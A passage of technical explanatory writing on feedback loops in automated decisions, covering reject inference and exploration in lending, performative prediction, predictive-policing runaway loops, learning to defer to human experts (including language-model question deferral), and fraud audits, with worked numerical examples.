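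This can happen with the crudest form of reject inference, which labels every refused applicant a defaulter. In the example above, the model approves 300 people from each batch, 200 of whom repay, and refuses 700. If the lender labels all 700 as defaulters, the model appears to have classified 900 of the 1,000 applicants correctly, although it classified only 700 correctly. In the new training data, 20% of applicants are labeled good payers, but the true share is 40%. The next model is therefore likely to approve fewer people, and the lender will label the additional refusals as defaulters too.

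Scarone and Baeza-Yates proposed exploration instead, in which the lender approves a small share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse and observes whether they repay. In their experiments, approving 2% to 5% was enough to reveal how severe the feedback loop was, at almost no cost. Accuracy was highest with no exploration, but the quality of the lender's refusals improved with exploration, so accuracy was a poor guide to whether exploration was worthwhile.

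A small percentage can be enough because an estimate's precision depends mainly on the number of test loans. The lender in the previous section refused 30% of applicants, and 60% of those it refused would have defaulted. If 10,000 people apply, approving 2% of the 3,000 refusals at random produces 60 test loans. About 24 of these borrowers repay, and the standard error of the estimated 40% repayment rate is about six percentage points. The lender would know that labelling every refused applicant a defaulter was badly wrong. It still couldn't tell which refused applicants were safe, since dividing 60 loans among ten kinds of applicant leaves only six of each.

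To get this information, the lender loses money on test loans that default. Kozodoi and colleagues assumed a $375 loan and a loss of half the debt on default. On those assumptions, the 36 defaults cost about $6,750, or 0.26% of the amount lent to the 7,000 ordinary borrowers, before counting any interest from the test loans. Approving 5% of refusals would cost about $17,000, or 0.64%.

Exploration can also harm borrowers. In the lending model in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), repayment raises a borrower's credit score, default lowers it, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. If the same were true here, the 24 test borrowers who repaid would have higher scores than if the lender had refused them, but the 36 who defaulted would have lower scores. A lender that counts only its own losses therefore underestimates the harm from exploration.

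### When retraining settles down

The people in these examples behave the same way whatever the model predicts, but a prediction can change the outcome. If a bank charges higher interest to someone it considers risky, the larger payments make default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions performative in *Performative Prediction* (2020), and ask whether repeated retraining eventually produces a model that stops changing.

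Suppose half of a bank's borrowers are risky and half are safe. When everyone pays the same interest, 70% of the risky borrowers default. The bank then starts basing interest on predicted risk, and each percentage point of predicted risk above 50% adds 0.2 points to the default rate. The first model predicts 70% for the risky borrowers, which raises their default rate to 74%. The next version predicts 74%, and the default rate rises to 74.8%. After a few more rounds, the prediction and the default rate are both 75%.

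This model is stable because retraining it on the outcomes it produces gives the same model again. Retraining reaches this model because the borrowers' response is weak, so each round shrinks the gap between the prediction and its stable value by 80%. If each extra point of predicted risk added more than one point to the default rate, retraining would move the prediction further from any stable value.

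Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the population of features and outcomes that results from using the model. Retraining chooses

θ(t + 1) = the parameters with the lowest average loss on D(θ(t))

The loss is the penalty for wrong predictions. Three numbers determine whether retraining converges:

- ε is the population's sensitivity, meaning the most that D(θ) can change for a given change in θ.
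- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. A large γ gives the loss a sharp minimum, so small changes in the data do not move the best model far.
- β limits how much the slope of the loss, as a function of θ, can change when the data change.

Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ ÷ β

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is below 1 whenever this condition holds. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) emphasises that the guarantee no longer applies if the loss lacks the required curvature or smoothness, or if the population is too sensitive.

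A stable model isn't necessarily the best one. The bank could lower its average squared error slightly, from 0.188 to 0.183, by predicting 83% for the risky kind of borrower and 17% for the safe kind. These predictions are too extreme, but the interest rates based on them would widen the gap between the two kinds' default rates, which would make defaults easier to predict. The risky borrowers would default more often, so the best model by this measure is worse for them. According to *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), the only stable model can even be the worst possible one.

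### Selective labels break the result

The convergence theorem assumes that the bank sees everyone's outcome after each round. Valdrighi and colleagues show that retraining can go wrong without this information, even when ε is zero and the population does not respond to the model.

In their example from the first section, every applicant would repay, but a lender using any weight θ above zero refuses the 90% with x = −1 and approves only the 10% with x = +1. The model estimates the chance of repayment as 1/(1 + e^(−θx)). Its loss for a person who repays is minus the natural logarithm of that estimate, so the average losses are

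Everyone: 0.9 × log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 × log(1 + e^(−θ))

Approved applicants only, for any θ above zero: log(1 + e^(−θ))

The loss over all applicants increases with θ, so the best allowed weight is 0. But the loss over approved applicants alone decreases with θ, so retraining sets the weight to the maximum allowed, which the table assumes is 2.

| θ | Predicted repayment, x = +1 | Predicted repayment, x = −1 | Loss on approved applicants (x = +1) | Loss on everyone |
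|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 0.13 | 1.93 |

The loss the lender measures falls by four-fifths while the true loss nearly triples. The example is artificial, since the model has no baseline term to capture a high repayment rate and can raise its prediction for approved applicants only by lowering it for the rest. But it proves that the original guarantee cannot extend to retraining on approved loans alone.

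### Retraining for the worst case

Valdrighi and colleagues instead propose that the lender retrain using real outcomes for approved applicants and a range of possible repayment rates for each refused applicant. The lender then chooses the model that performs best when the refused applicants' unknown outcomes are unfavourable to the model.

For one refused applicant, let L₁ be the loss if the person would repay and L₀ the loss if not. The expected loss at repayment rate q is L₀ + q × (L₁ − L₀). This changes in a straight line as q changes, so the worst case is always at l or u. To make the calculation easier to optimise, the researchers replace the larger of the two values with a smooth formula that is always slightly higher:

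L₀ + log( e^(l × (L₁ − L₀)) + e^(u × (L₁ − L₀)) )

The smoothing makes the rule less pessimistic than its name suggests. If a refused applicant's repayment rate is between 10% and 30%, the prediction that minimises this formula is about 21%, close to the middle of the range.

The lender can estimate a range for refused applicants' repayment rates from similar people it has approved, if it knows how quickly repayment rates can change as features change. Suppose the rate can change by at most 15 percentage points for each unit of difference between two applicants' features. If approved applicants of one kind repay 60% of the time, the repayment rate for refused applicants one unit away must be between 45% and 75%. Other approved applicants, including those from earlier rounds, can narrow this range further.

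In the two-point example, if the lender knows nothing about the refused 90%, their repayment rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and the new rule sets θ to about 0.11. That is much closer to the correct weight of 0 than the maximum of 2 is, but the lender refuses these applicants at any positive weight, and so still refuses 90% of good payers. Suppose instead that the repayment rate can change by at most 0.15 per unit. The refused applicants are two units away from approved ones who always repay, so their rate must be at least 70%. The rule then sets θ to 0, and the lender approves everyone.

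The guarantee limits how far the model's parameters can end up from the stable model that complete outcomes would give. If κ is the largest gap that one round of worst-case retraining can create, and η = εβ/γ is below 1, the long-run distance is at most

κ ÷ (1 − η)

The limit on κ is proportional to the share of applicants refused times the average width of their ranges. If a lender that refuses 40% of applicants narrows their ranges from 100 points to 10, the limit falls by 90%. The theorem does not guarantee that the model will stabilize. It also does not guarantee correct decisions, because even a small error in the parameters can put many people on the wrong side of a cut-off.

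Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method in a simulation based on the credit scores of black and white Americans. In each of 400 rounds, a lender scored 100,000 applicants and approved those with at least a 50% predicted chance of repayment. The model's predictions then affected people's credit scores, and the simulation also penalized the lender for differences between the two groups' average predictions. The ranges for refused applicants soon narrowed to about ten percentage points and later to eight.

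Worst-case retraining came closest to the stable model and nearly matched the loss of a lender that saw every outcome. Training only on approved applicants ended further from the stable model, and reusing data from earlier rounds hardly helped. A doubly robust method diverged, perhaps because a strict cut-off left no overlap between approved and rejected applicants.

The researchers gave the method the correct limit on how quickly repayment rates could change. Setting the limit 50% too high increased the distance from the stable model from 0.212 to 0.282. Setting it 50% too low reduced the distance to 0.159, although the guarantee might no longer hold. The loss was 0.336 in every case, so the simulated lender did not need a very accurate figure. But with a strict cut-off, the lender could not learn the limit from its approved loans alone. In another experiment, the researchers estimated the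 limit from a small number of applicants approved at random, which is a form of exploration.

### When a test loan is worth its price

A lender can treat exploration as buying information. Suppose each repaid loan earns $200 and each default costs $800, so the lender breaks even at a repayment rate of 80%. The lender thinks a new group's rate is equally likely to be 90% or 60%. The average is 75%, so it expects to lose $50 on each loan to the group.

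Twenty test loans would therefore lose $1,000 on average. Suppose the lender continues only if at least 16 borrowers repay. A group with a 90% repayment rate passes this test 96% of the time, and one with a 60% rate passes 5% of the time. If another 1,000 people from the group apply, the lender can expect to gain about $42,000 after accounting for test losses and wrong decisions.

The same test would lose money if fewer than 24 more people applied, because later loans would not earn back the $1,000. A profit-seeking lender therefore has less reason to test small groups. This adds to the disadvantage that Komiyama and Noda found for minorities in hiring.

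Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, worked out the best rule for a lender that can reconsider after every loan. All applicants belong to one group with an unknown repayment rate. If c is the break-even rate, a repaid loan earns 1 − c, a default loses c, and a refusal earns nothing. After n loans with an estimated repayment rate p, the value of the best strategy is

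V(n, p) = the larger of 0 and p − c + δ × [p × V(after a repayment) + (1 − p) × V(after a default)]

The discount factor δ is below 1 and reflects how much the lender values future profits. The term p − c is the expected profit on the next loan, and the part in square brackets is the value of what comes later, including the benefit of better decisions. The lender should continue lending as long as the two together are above zero, even if the next loan is expected to lose money.

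Wei proves that the lowest acceptable estimate rises towards c as loans accumulate, because each new outcome changes the estimate less. Suppose c is 80% and three of the first four loans have been repaid, so the estimate is 75%. One more repayment raises it to 80%, while a default lowers it to 60%. After 300 repayments from 400 loans, the estimate is also 75%, but another repayment raises it by only 0.06 percentage points. The lender would probably have to make many more losing loans to change its decision, so it should stop lending.

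Even under the best rule, a creditworthy group can permanently lose access to loans if enough of its early borrowers default, like the group in the first section that repaid six of its first ten loans. Exploration makes this less likely but does not rule it out, because a lender that discounts the future will not keep making loans at an expected loss indefinitely to learn about the group.

The result changes if the lender cares only about its average profit over an unlimited future. Wei proves that such a lender should always give applicants some chance of approval, because temporary losses disappear in the long-run average. Real lenders have limited patience, so a regulator that wanted them to keep testing applicants this way might have to require it or help cover the losses.

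### Fixed cut-offs and random approval

Most lenders use the same cut-off for all their different kinds of applicant. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) proves that a lender that starts with a faulty cut-off can retrain on the resulting data and still end up with a rule that loses profit.

Suppose a bank has always refused applicants who have been in their job for less than a year, although 90% of them would repay. The bank looks for the rule that would have made the most profit on its past loans. A rule that approves these applicants scores the same on those loans as an otherwise identical rule that refuses them, because none of the loans went to them. The bank could choose the better rule only by luck, and making more loans under the old cut-off would not change this.

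Kilbertus and colleagues recommend replacing the cut-off with a probability of approval that rises with the score but never reaches zero. If the lender approves a certain kind of applicant 5% of the time, it can give each of those loans a weight of 20 to represent all applicants of that kind. It can then gradually adjust the probabilities to increase profit, and can add a penalty for unequal approval rates. In experiments with simulated and real data, this method improved both profit and fairness compared with training a predictor and applying a cut-off. However, Wei points out that it does not count the cost of the decisions the lender makes while it learns.

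A lender can explore without approving applicants at random. Wei's rule for a lender that discounts the future sets a more lenient cut-off for groups with little data. With random approval, the lender knows each applicant's chance of approval, so it can weight the resulting loans correctly and use them to test other rules. However, two identical applicants can receive different decisions by chance.

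Lenders can also limit how much they explore. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes a strategy that limits the cost of collecting data and reports that it eventually increases profit and makes decisions more equitable across groups. When nobody knows how features affect outcomes, Chien and colleagues suggest combining random approval with recourse, which gives refused people a realistic way to get approved later.

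### Patrols that find the crime they look for

In lending, overestimates of creditworthiness tend to correct themselves, whereas in predictive policing, too much attention to a district can produce records that seem to justify that attention.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) analyses this with an urn model. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball, each representing a district. Each day, the police draw a ball to decide which district to patrol, then put it back. If the patrol finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. Patrols find a crime 11% of the time in the red district and 10% of the time in the blue one.

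At first, each district is equally likely to get the patrol, and the police add red balls slightly faster than blue ones. More red balls mean more patrols in the red district, where they find more crimes and add more red balls. In the long run, almost every patrol goes to that district, although its crime rate is only slightly higher.

The police can correct this by dividing each crime they find by the chance of a patrol in that district, the same weighting that lenders can use with random approvals. A crime found in a district with a 20% chance of a patrol then counts as five. The weighted totals grow in the ratio 11 to 10, and the red district's share of patrols settles at about 52%. The original method goes wrong because it counts crimes without adjusting for the number of patrols. A lender that calculates a repayment rate already divides by the number of loans. The correction fails if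 the police stop patrolling a district.

### Alerts that prevent what they predict

A hospital may record an outcome for every patient and still retrain its model on misleading data. Valdrighi and colleagues mention a case in which a high-risk prediction leads to early treatment that prevents the disease. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) includes this type of loop in a classification of feedback loops, because the decision changes the outcome that later becomes a training label.

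Suppose a model warns staff about 100 similar patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. The staff treat all 100 and prevent 45 of the 60 cases, so 15 patients deteriorate. In the hospital's records, the other 85 alerts look like false alarms, although in 45 of those cases treatment prevented the deterioration.

A model retrained on these records estimates the patients' risk at 15%. If the hospital issues alerts only above 30%, the next 100 similar patients receive no alert, and 60 of them deteriorate. Retraining on their records raises the estimate to 60%, and the hospital issues alerts again. The model keeps alternating between the two estimates because a small change in predicted risk near the cut-off can switch treatment on or off. Perdomo and colleagues' condition rules out such an abrupt response.

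The hospital could instead predict what would happen to patients without treatment, using the counterfactual approach that researchers applied to child-abuse hotline calls. It could also learn the true risk by withholding a few alerts at random, but some patients might then deteriorate because they weren't treated.

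## Models that pass cases to human experts

The lenders in these examples let a model make every decision. Many organisations instead use a deferral policy, under which the model decides the clear cases and a person decides the rest.

### When to defer

In an older approach called rejection learning, a model declines to decide whenever it is too uncertain. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, argued that the choice should also depend on how well the person would do, and called their alternative learning to defer. The standard rule is to defer a case with recorded features X if

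cost of an error × P(model wrong | X) > cost of an error × P(expert wrong | X) + cost of review

Suppose a model checks skin images for melanoma, a wrong diagnosis costs $1,000, and a doctor's review costs $50. Madras and colleagues give the example of melanomas without pigment, which may be hard for a model to diagnose and even harder for a doctor.

| Kind of case | Model wrong | Doctor wrong | Expected cost if the model decides | Expected cost if the doctor decides |
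|---|---|---|---|---|
| With pigment | 10% | 2% | $100 | $70 |
| Without pigment | 30% | 40% | $300 | $450 |

The hospital should send the doctor the cases with pigment. A rule that considered only the model's uncertainty would send the others.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that this comparison minimises errors when deferring to the expert carries no penalty. They also show why training the model and the deferral rule together can help. If a doctor is always right about one large group of patients, a simple model can be fitted to the other patients alone. But such a model is of little use for the first group if the doctor is away.

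To learn the rule this way, a developer needs the features, the true outcome and the expert's decision for every training case.

### What a working system records

A lender that already uses a deferral policy has complete information for very few cases. Suppose it receives 1,000 applications.

| Decision | Applications | Reviewer's decision recorded | Outcome recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model approves | 500 | No | Yes |
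| Model refuses | 200 | No | No |
| Model defers, reviewer approves | 180 | Yes | Yes |
| Model defers, reviewer refuses | 120 | Yes | No |

The lender has outcomes for 680 applications, but a reviewer decided only 180 of them. The reviewer approved all 180, so the lender can use these records to find mistaken approvals but not mistaken refusals.

Suppose 18 of those 180 borrowers default, and the model alone would have approved all 300 deferred applicants. If a bad loan and a wrongful refusal are equally serious errors, whether the model or the reviewer did better depends on how many of the 120 people without outcomes the lender assumes would have defaulted.

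| Share of the 120 who would have repaid | Reviewer's errors | Model's errors | Effect on the next rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 138 | Defers more |
| Half | 78 | 78 | Defers less, since review costs money |
| All | 138 | 18 | Defers less |

Leaving out the 120 refused cases doesn't solve the problem. The reviewer approved the remaining 180 and the model would have done the same, so each has 18 errors and the review seems to achieve nothing. The next deferral rule would therefore send fewer cases to the reviewer, even if the reviewer's refusals had prevented many defaults.

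The missing outcomes can also hide a reviewer's bias. Madras and colleagues wanted models to defer less often where the reviewer is biased against a group. But if a reviewer refuses applicants from that group who would have repaid, the lender has no repayments to show that the refusals were wrong.

For the 500 automatic approvals, the lender can count the bad loans but doesn't know whether a reviewer would have avoided them. For the 200 automatic refusals, it doesn't know who would have defaulted or what a reviewer would have decided. If the model is wrong about the refused applicants, the next version will be trained without evidence that they should be approved or sent to a person. The same gap led retraining to the wrong model in the example by Valdrighi and colleagues.

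Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, describe the problem in online fraud detection, where analysts might review only the most difficult 5% of purchases. They conclude that a learning-to-defer system cannot be updated with the data it produces. Mozannar and Sontag suggested predicting what the expert would have decided on cases they never saw. Leitão and colleagues object that this fails when the reviewed cases are not a random sample. An analyst who judges 80% of difficult purchases correctly might judge nearly all the easy ones correctly, but this can't be checked because the records contain none of the analyst's decisions on easy purchases.

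### When the reviewer's verdict is the label

On a social media platform, a reviewer decides whether a post breaks the rules, and the platform usually treats that decision as the correct label. If the 1,000 applications were posts, the platform would have labels for all 300 deferred posts, including the 120 that the reviewer removed, but none for the 700 that the model handled alone.

The unlabelled share can be far larger in practice. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites figures from Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts a month per reviewer.

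In these records, the reviewer's verdict defines the right answer, so the reviewer can never appear to be wrong. If the platform bases its next deferral rule on them, it will defer too many cases of any kind that its reviewers judge badly.

The platform can also keep overestimating the model's accuracy on some kind of post, because it stops sending those posts to reviewers and gets no more labels. An underestimate gets corrected, because the platform sends more of those posts to reviewers and can use their verdicts to revise its estimate. In lending, by contrast, the errors that persist are underestimates of applicants.

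### Learning from the results of past actions

*Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method that uses the action a person took and the reward that followed, such as the profit on a loan, so it doesn't need a correct answer for every case. Refusing a loan has a known reward of zero, even though nobody knows whether the applicant would have repaid.

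For each past case, let r be the reward and C the cost of a person's time. Let p₀ be the chance that a person would take the recorded action in a case like this, p the chance that the algorithm would take it, and d the chance that the new system sends the case to a person. The method chooses the algorithm and the deferral rule that maximise the total of

d × (r − C) + (1 − d) × r × p ÷ p₀

The first part assumes that people will do as well as they did before. The second estimates the algorithm's reward by inverse-probability weighting.

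Suppose loan officers approved 60 of 100 applicants with the same recorded features. Of these, 54 repaid, earning $200 each, and six defaulted, costing $800 each, for a profit of $6,000. Subtracting $20 of an officer's time for each of the 100 applications leaves $4,000. The method estimates the profit from an algorithm that would approve all 100 by dividing the $6,000 by 0.6, the share the officers approved. The result is $10,000, which is more than $4,000, so the method sends these applicants to the algorithm.

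That estimate relies on ignorability. If the officers had noticed unrecorded warning signs, and 12 of the 40 people they refused would have defaulted, approving everyone would earn only $2,000, less than the lender would earn by keeping its officers.

The method also needs overlap, which fails where people always take the same action. One variant, from *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023), treats such consistency as a sign of expertise, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did with hotline screeners. Another variant sends people any case unlike the past ones.

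The 2021 method also assumes that people made all the past decisions and that rewards arrive immediately. It therefore suits a lender about to introduce its first model better than one with 700 automatic decisions already in its records. Leitão and colleagues similarly object that the method still needs a human decision for every training case.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on datasets where they knew the right answers but showed the system only the reward for each action taken. In one test, five crowd workers had each classified the same sentences. A correct decision scored one point, minus a penalty for any human work.

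| Cost of each human decision | People alone | Algorithm alone | Algorithm and a random worker | Algorithm and a chosen worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 231 | 250 | 270 |
| 0.1 | 220 | 231 | 240 | 245 |
| 0.3 | 160 | 231 | 230 | 230 |

When human work was free, a system that could choose which worker to ask performed best. It never chose the worker who was right only 64% of the time. At a cost of 0.3, human help no longer improved the score.

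Combining people and algorithms helped less when the algorithm was better. On a set of images, the combined system scored 79, compared with 67 for a very small neural network alone, and 86, compared with 78 for a somewhat larger one. This makes sense under ignorability, because people can do better than the algorithm only where it has not learned everything it could from the recorded features.

### Allowing for what the experts saw

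Gao and Yin (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, use a sensitivity analysis like the ones for loans. They assume a limit on how much unrecorded information could have changed the odds of each decision. If doctors treat half of the patients with certain recorded features and the limit is a factor of 4, each of those patients had between a 20% and an 80% chance of treatment. The method then chooses the algorithm and deferral rule that perform best when these chances are as unfavourable as the limit allows.

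Gao and Yin illustrate this with an example, restated here for 100 patients. The doctor can tell the two types apart, even though they look the same in the records.

| Type of patient | Number | Benefit if treated | Benefit if untreated | Number the doctor treats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment helps | 50 | 2 | 0 | 40 |
| Treatment does harm | 50 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

The doctor's decisions produce an average benefit of 1.2, while treating everyone would produce 1.0. But the 50 treated patients in the records have an average benefit of 1.6, because most of them are the type that treatment helps. A method that assumes ignorability would predict a benefit of 1.6 from treating everyone and wrongly replace the doctor.

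With a factor of 4, the least favourable possibility is that each of the 40 patients who benefited had an 80% chance of treatment and each of the 10 who didn't had a 20% chance. Each group then represents 50 patients. Treating everyone would have an average benefit of 1.0, so the method leaves these patients with the doctor.

As with the judge who noticed family support, even the best possible algorithm could not replace the doctor here.

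In simulations, a robust algorithm alone was almost never better than the human decision-makers, but a combination of the two was better when the assumed factor was close to the true one. When the assumed factor was much too small, none of the methods improved on a simple baseline policy. In tests based on real credit applications and a stroke trial, too large a factor reduced the gains but did not eliminate them. Gao and Yin simulated the unrecorded information in these tests, so the results don't show how much real loan officers or doctors know. The method still needs overlap, meaning that every action had at least some minimum chance of being chosen.

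### Comparing cases on either side of the cutoff

An organisation may also want to know whether its existing deferral rule helps. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) covers systems that score each case by how likely a person is to do better than the model, then defer every case that scores above a cutoff.

An organisation can easily compare people with the model on the deferred cases if it can also run the model on those cases and knows the right answers. In a hate-speech dataset, Palomba and colleagues found that when the system deferred about a tenth of cases, people were 29.5 percentage points more accurate than the model on those cases. That raises the accuracy of the whole system by only about three points, because the model still decides the other nine tenths.

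Sometimes the model's answers to deferred cases are unavailable, for instance when a company won't release them to an auditor. The researchers then use a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above the cutoff with cases just below it. If the model is right about 80% of cases just below the cutoff and people are right about 88% of cases just above it, deferral raises accuracy at the cutoff by eight percentage points.

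This assumes that the model's accuracy would not change abruptly at the cutoff if the model decided the cases on both sides, and that the same is true of people. An analyst can sometimes find evidence against this assumption but can never confirm it.

An auditor can learn little from the result about cases far from the cutoff, where either the model's answers or the people's are still missing. In Palomba and colleagues' simulated data, people were 36 percentage points less accurate than the model at the cutoff that left 20% of cases to the model, but 49 points more accurate at the cutoff that left it 60%. An auditor who studied one of these cutoffs and assumed the result held at the other would have been wrong about whether people or the model were more accurate there.

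The estimates can also be imprecise because few cases lie close to any cutoff. Many of the estimates from the four real datasets were not statistically significant. One exception was a gain of 35 points for the hate-speech data, at the cutoff that left 90% of posts to the model.

Both kinds of comparison also require the true outcome for every test case, which a lender does not have. Suppose the model approves all 100 applicants just below the cutoff, and 80 repay. A reviewer sees 100 similar applicants just above it and approves 60, of whom 54 repay. In the recorded outcomes, the model is right 80% of the time and the reviewer 90%. But if 80 of the reviewer's 100 applicants would also have repaid, the reviewer refused 26 good payers and was right about only 68 people, which is 12 points less accurate than the model instead of 10 points more.

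The lender can correct the comparison here because the model approved everyone just below the cutoff, so the lender can see how often such people repay. It can't do this where the model refuses everyone just below the cutoff. On a platform where the reviewer's verdict is the label, cases below the cutoff have no labels.

### Collecting labels while the system runs

Another option is to choose which cases to defer based partly on which labels the system needs. This is difficult when reviewers have limited time, because each extra case delays others.

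Lykouris and Weng studied this problem in content moderation. Platforms often send reviewers the posts whose estimated harmfulness lies between two fixed thresholds. A rule based only on the benefit to the current post will request too few reviews, because each verdict also improves later decisions about similar posts. Lykouris and Weng therefore add a priority queue for posts whose labels would be especially useful for learning. It holds at most one post at a time, which limits how much of the reviewers' time it uses.

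*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) considers systems that receive feedback only on the option they choose and whose available experts change over time. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a more restricted case in which a language model's answers receive no feedback unless the system sends the question to an expert. The label arrives only when the expert reaches that question in the queue.

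In the experiments, the language model answers each question 20 times. The system takes the most common answer and uses the number of matching answers as a confidence level. It then either gives that answer to the user or defers the question.

Let h be the model's accuracy at the question's confidence level, and b the number of questions already waiting. The best rule is to defer if

cost of a wrong answer × (1 − h) > M(b)

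M(b) is the penalty for the review plus the expected penalty for the extra waiting it causes, including for later questions. The researchers set the penalty at 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per question for each round of waiting. In each round, one question arrives and the experts have a 35% chance of completing a review.

If reviews were immediate, the system should defer whenever the model's accuracy is below 75%. With the queue, the threshold is at most 69%, and in the final round it falls to 35% if four questions are already waiting.

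### Why the system defers questions the model could answer

The system doesn't know h at the start and has to learn it from completed reviews. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm, KL-PBD, uses a cautious estimate:

1. For each confidence level, count the completed reviews, n, and the share in which the model was right, s.
2. Find the lowest accuracy q that is still reasonably compatible with those reviews.
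3. Apply the deferral rule as if the model's accuracy at each level were q.
4. Repeat the calculation as new labels arrive.

For a run of T questions, q is the lowest value that satisfies

n × [ s × log(s ÷ q) + (1 − s) × log((1 − s) ÷ (1 − q)) ] ≤ log T + log log T

The expression in square brackets measures how far the observed accuracy s is from a possible true accuracy q. With more reviews, a smaller gap is enough to rule out a value of q. If a level has no reviews, q is zero, so the system tends to defer questions at that level unless the queue is too long.

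Suppose T is 100,000. If the model has been right in all 20 reviews at some level, q is about 50%. If it has been right in all 39, q passes the 69% threshold, and the system will accept the model's answers at that level even when the queue is empty. If the model is right 90% of the time, q passes the threshold after about 115 reviews.

Many of those 115 reviews are not worthwhile for the reviewed questions alone, because an answer with a 90% chance of being correct has an expected error cost of 0.10, while a review costs at least 0.25. But the system needs some reviews to learn whether accuracy is 90% or much lower.

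A system that used the observed accuracy s instead of q could easily stop deferring too soon. Suppose the model is right only half the time at some level, but its first reviewed answer is correct. The estimate is now 100%, so the system stops deferring questions at that level. Unless others are already in the queue, it gets no more labels to correct the estimate. It then loses up to 0.19 on every later question at that level, whereas the loss from cautious testing ends once the system has enough reviews.

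### How well the cautious rule works

Saketos and colleagues measure regret, the extra cost compared with the best policy for a system that already knows the model's accuracy at each of K confidence levels. If every accuracy is at least γ away from the thresholds at which the best decision changes, the algorithm's regret grows no faster than in proportion to

K × log T ÷ γ

Without such a gap, the total extra cost grows roughly as the square root of K × T in the worst case. In both cases, the average per question approaches zero as the system handles more questions. The researchers also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general.

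They tested the algorithm on school mathematics, competition mathematics and medical exam questions, using small Qwen models. The table gives the average regret over 100 runs of 100,000 questions for Qwen3-4B, the largest of these models.

| Method | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| KL-PBD+, a less cautious version | 35 | 108 | 40 |
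| Observed accuracy, with no caution | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Share of matching answers treated as accuracy | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |
| A cautious rule that ignores waiting costs | 224 | 7,647 | 7,611 |

Agreement among answers was a reasonably good estimate of their accuracy in mathematics but a poor one in medicine. When all 20 answers to a medical question matched, they were right only 79% of the time, and accuracy barely varied across lower levels of agreement.

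The less cautious version did best in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, so the original seems to request more reviews than necessary. However, the published guarantees apply to the original.

Without caution, results depended heavily on early luck. For one small model on competition mathematics, regret ranged from 11 to 10,658 across the 100 runs. Runs that deferred fewer questions generally had higher regret, as one would expect if a few lucky answers had ended the reviews too early.

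The guarantees assume that the mix of questions stays the same, that the organization using the system knows its costs, and that the experts are always right. If experts make mistakes, the algorithm learns how often the model agrees with them, which may differ from how often the model is correct. The algorithm doesn't suit lending, because a review that ends in a refusal produces no label.

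## Payment fraud: random audits of automatic approvals and blocks

Online payment systems often use a model that approves payments with a low fraud score, blocks those with a high score, and sends the rest to an analyst. *Microsoft Uses Machine Learning and Optimization to Reduce E-Commerce Fraud* (Nanduri, Jia and colleagues, 2020) describes such a system at Microsoft. Each review cost $3 to $20 and delayed the purchase by two to six hours, so the company had good reason to automate as many decisions as it safely could.

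Labels showing whether a payment was safe arrive late. A cardholder has to notice an unfamiliar charge and dispute it, and the bank then takes the money back from the merchant in a chargeback. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat's 2018 talk about the online payments company Stripe, described waiting 60 days for disputes to come in before using payments to train or test a model. Some victims never report the fraud, and a blocked payment cannot lead to a chargeback.

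Analysts review only the payments to which the model gives middling scores, so their findings do not show how common fraud is among payments approved or blocked automatically. If 8% of reviewed payments are fraudulent, the rate among automatic approvals could still be 0.1% or 3%, depending on how accurate the low scores are. Published tests often leave out blocked payments too. *SR-Fraud* (2026) compares fraud-detection systems, including one that uses a language model, on 16,140 payments that an earlier system had allowed, so its results do not show how well any of them would judge the payments the earlier system blocked.

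A random audit of automatic approvals mainly takes staff time. The company can learn the real outcome of a payment it would have blocked only by letting it through.

### Letting through payments the model would block

Manapat described retraining a fraud model after a year, with the same features and method, and getting much worse test results. Fraudsters had changed their behaviour somewhat, but Manapat attributed the decline mainly to the first model, which had blocked the payments it scored as riskiest. The outcomes of those payments were therefore missing from the new data. Nanduri and colleagues warn of the same feedback loop at Microsoft, where a system that rejects nearly all fraud leaves few confirmed cases to train the next system.

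Stripe's answer was a form of exploration, letting through a random sample of the payments its model would block. In Manapat's invented example, a model would block 100,000 of a million payments, but the company lets 5% of those 100,000 through. Of these 5,000 payments, 4,000 are fraudulent. Each one stands for 20 in the full group, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 must be fraudulent. Another 10,000 of the 900,000 payments the model approves turn out to be fraudulent, so the model catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%.

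The company pays for this information with fraud losses, and Manapat suggested budgeting for them, at say $10,000 a month. Most of the budget should go on payments just above the cut-off, where the model is least certain. But a payment that had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through counts as 10,000 payments in the estimates, so Stripe's estimates over a rolling 90 days jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the window.

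A fraudster may also try the same card ten times in a row. Those attempts are not independent, so Manapat recommended making one random choice for the whole checkout session.

### How many clean audits a limit requires

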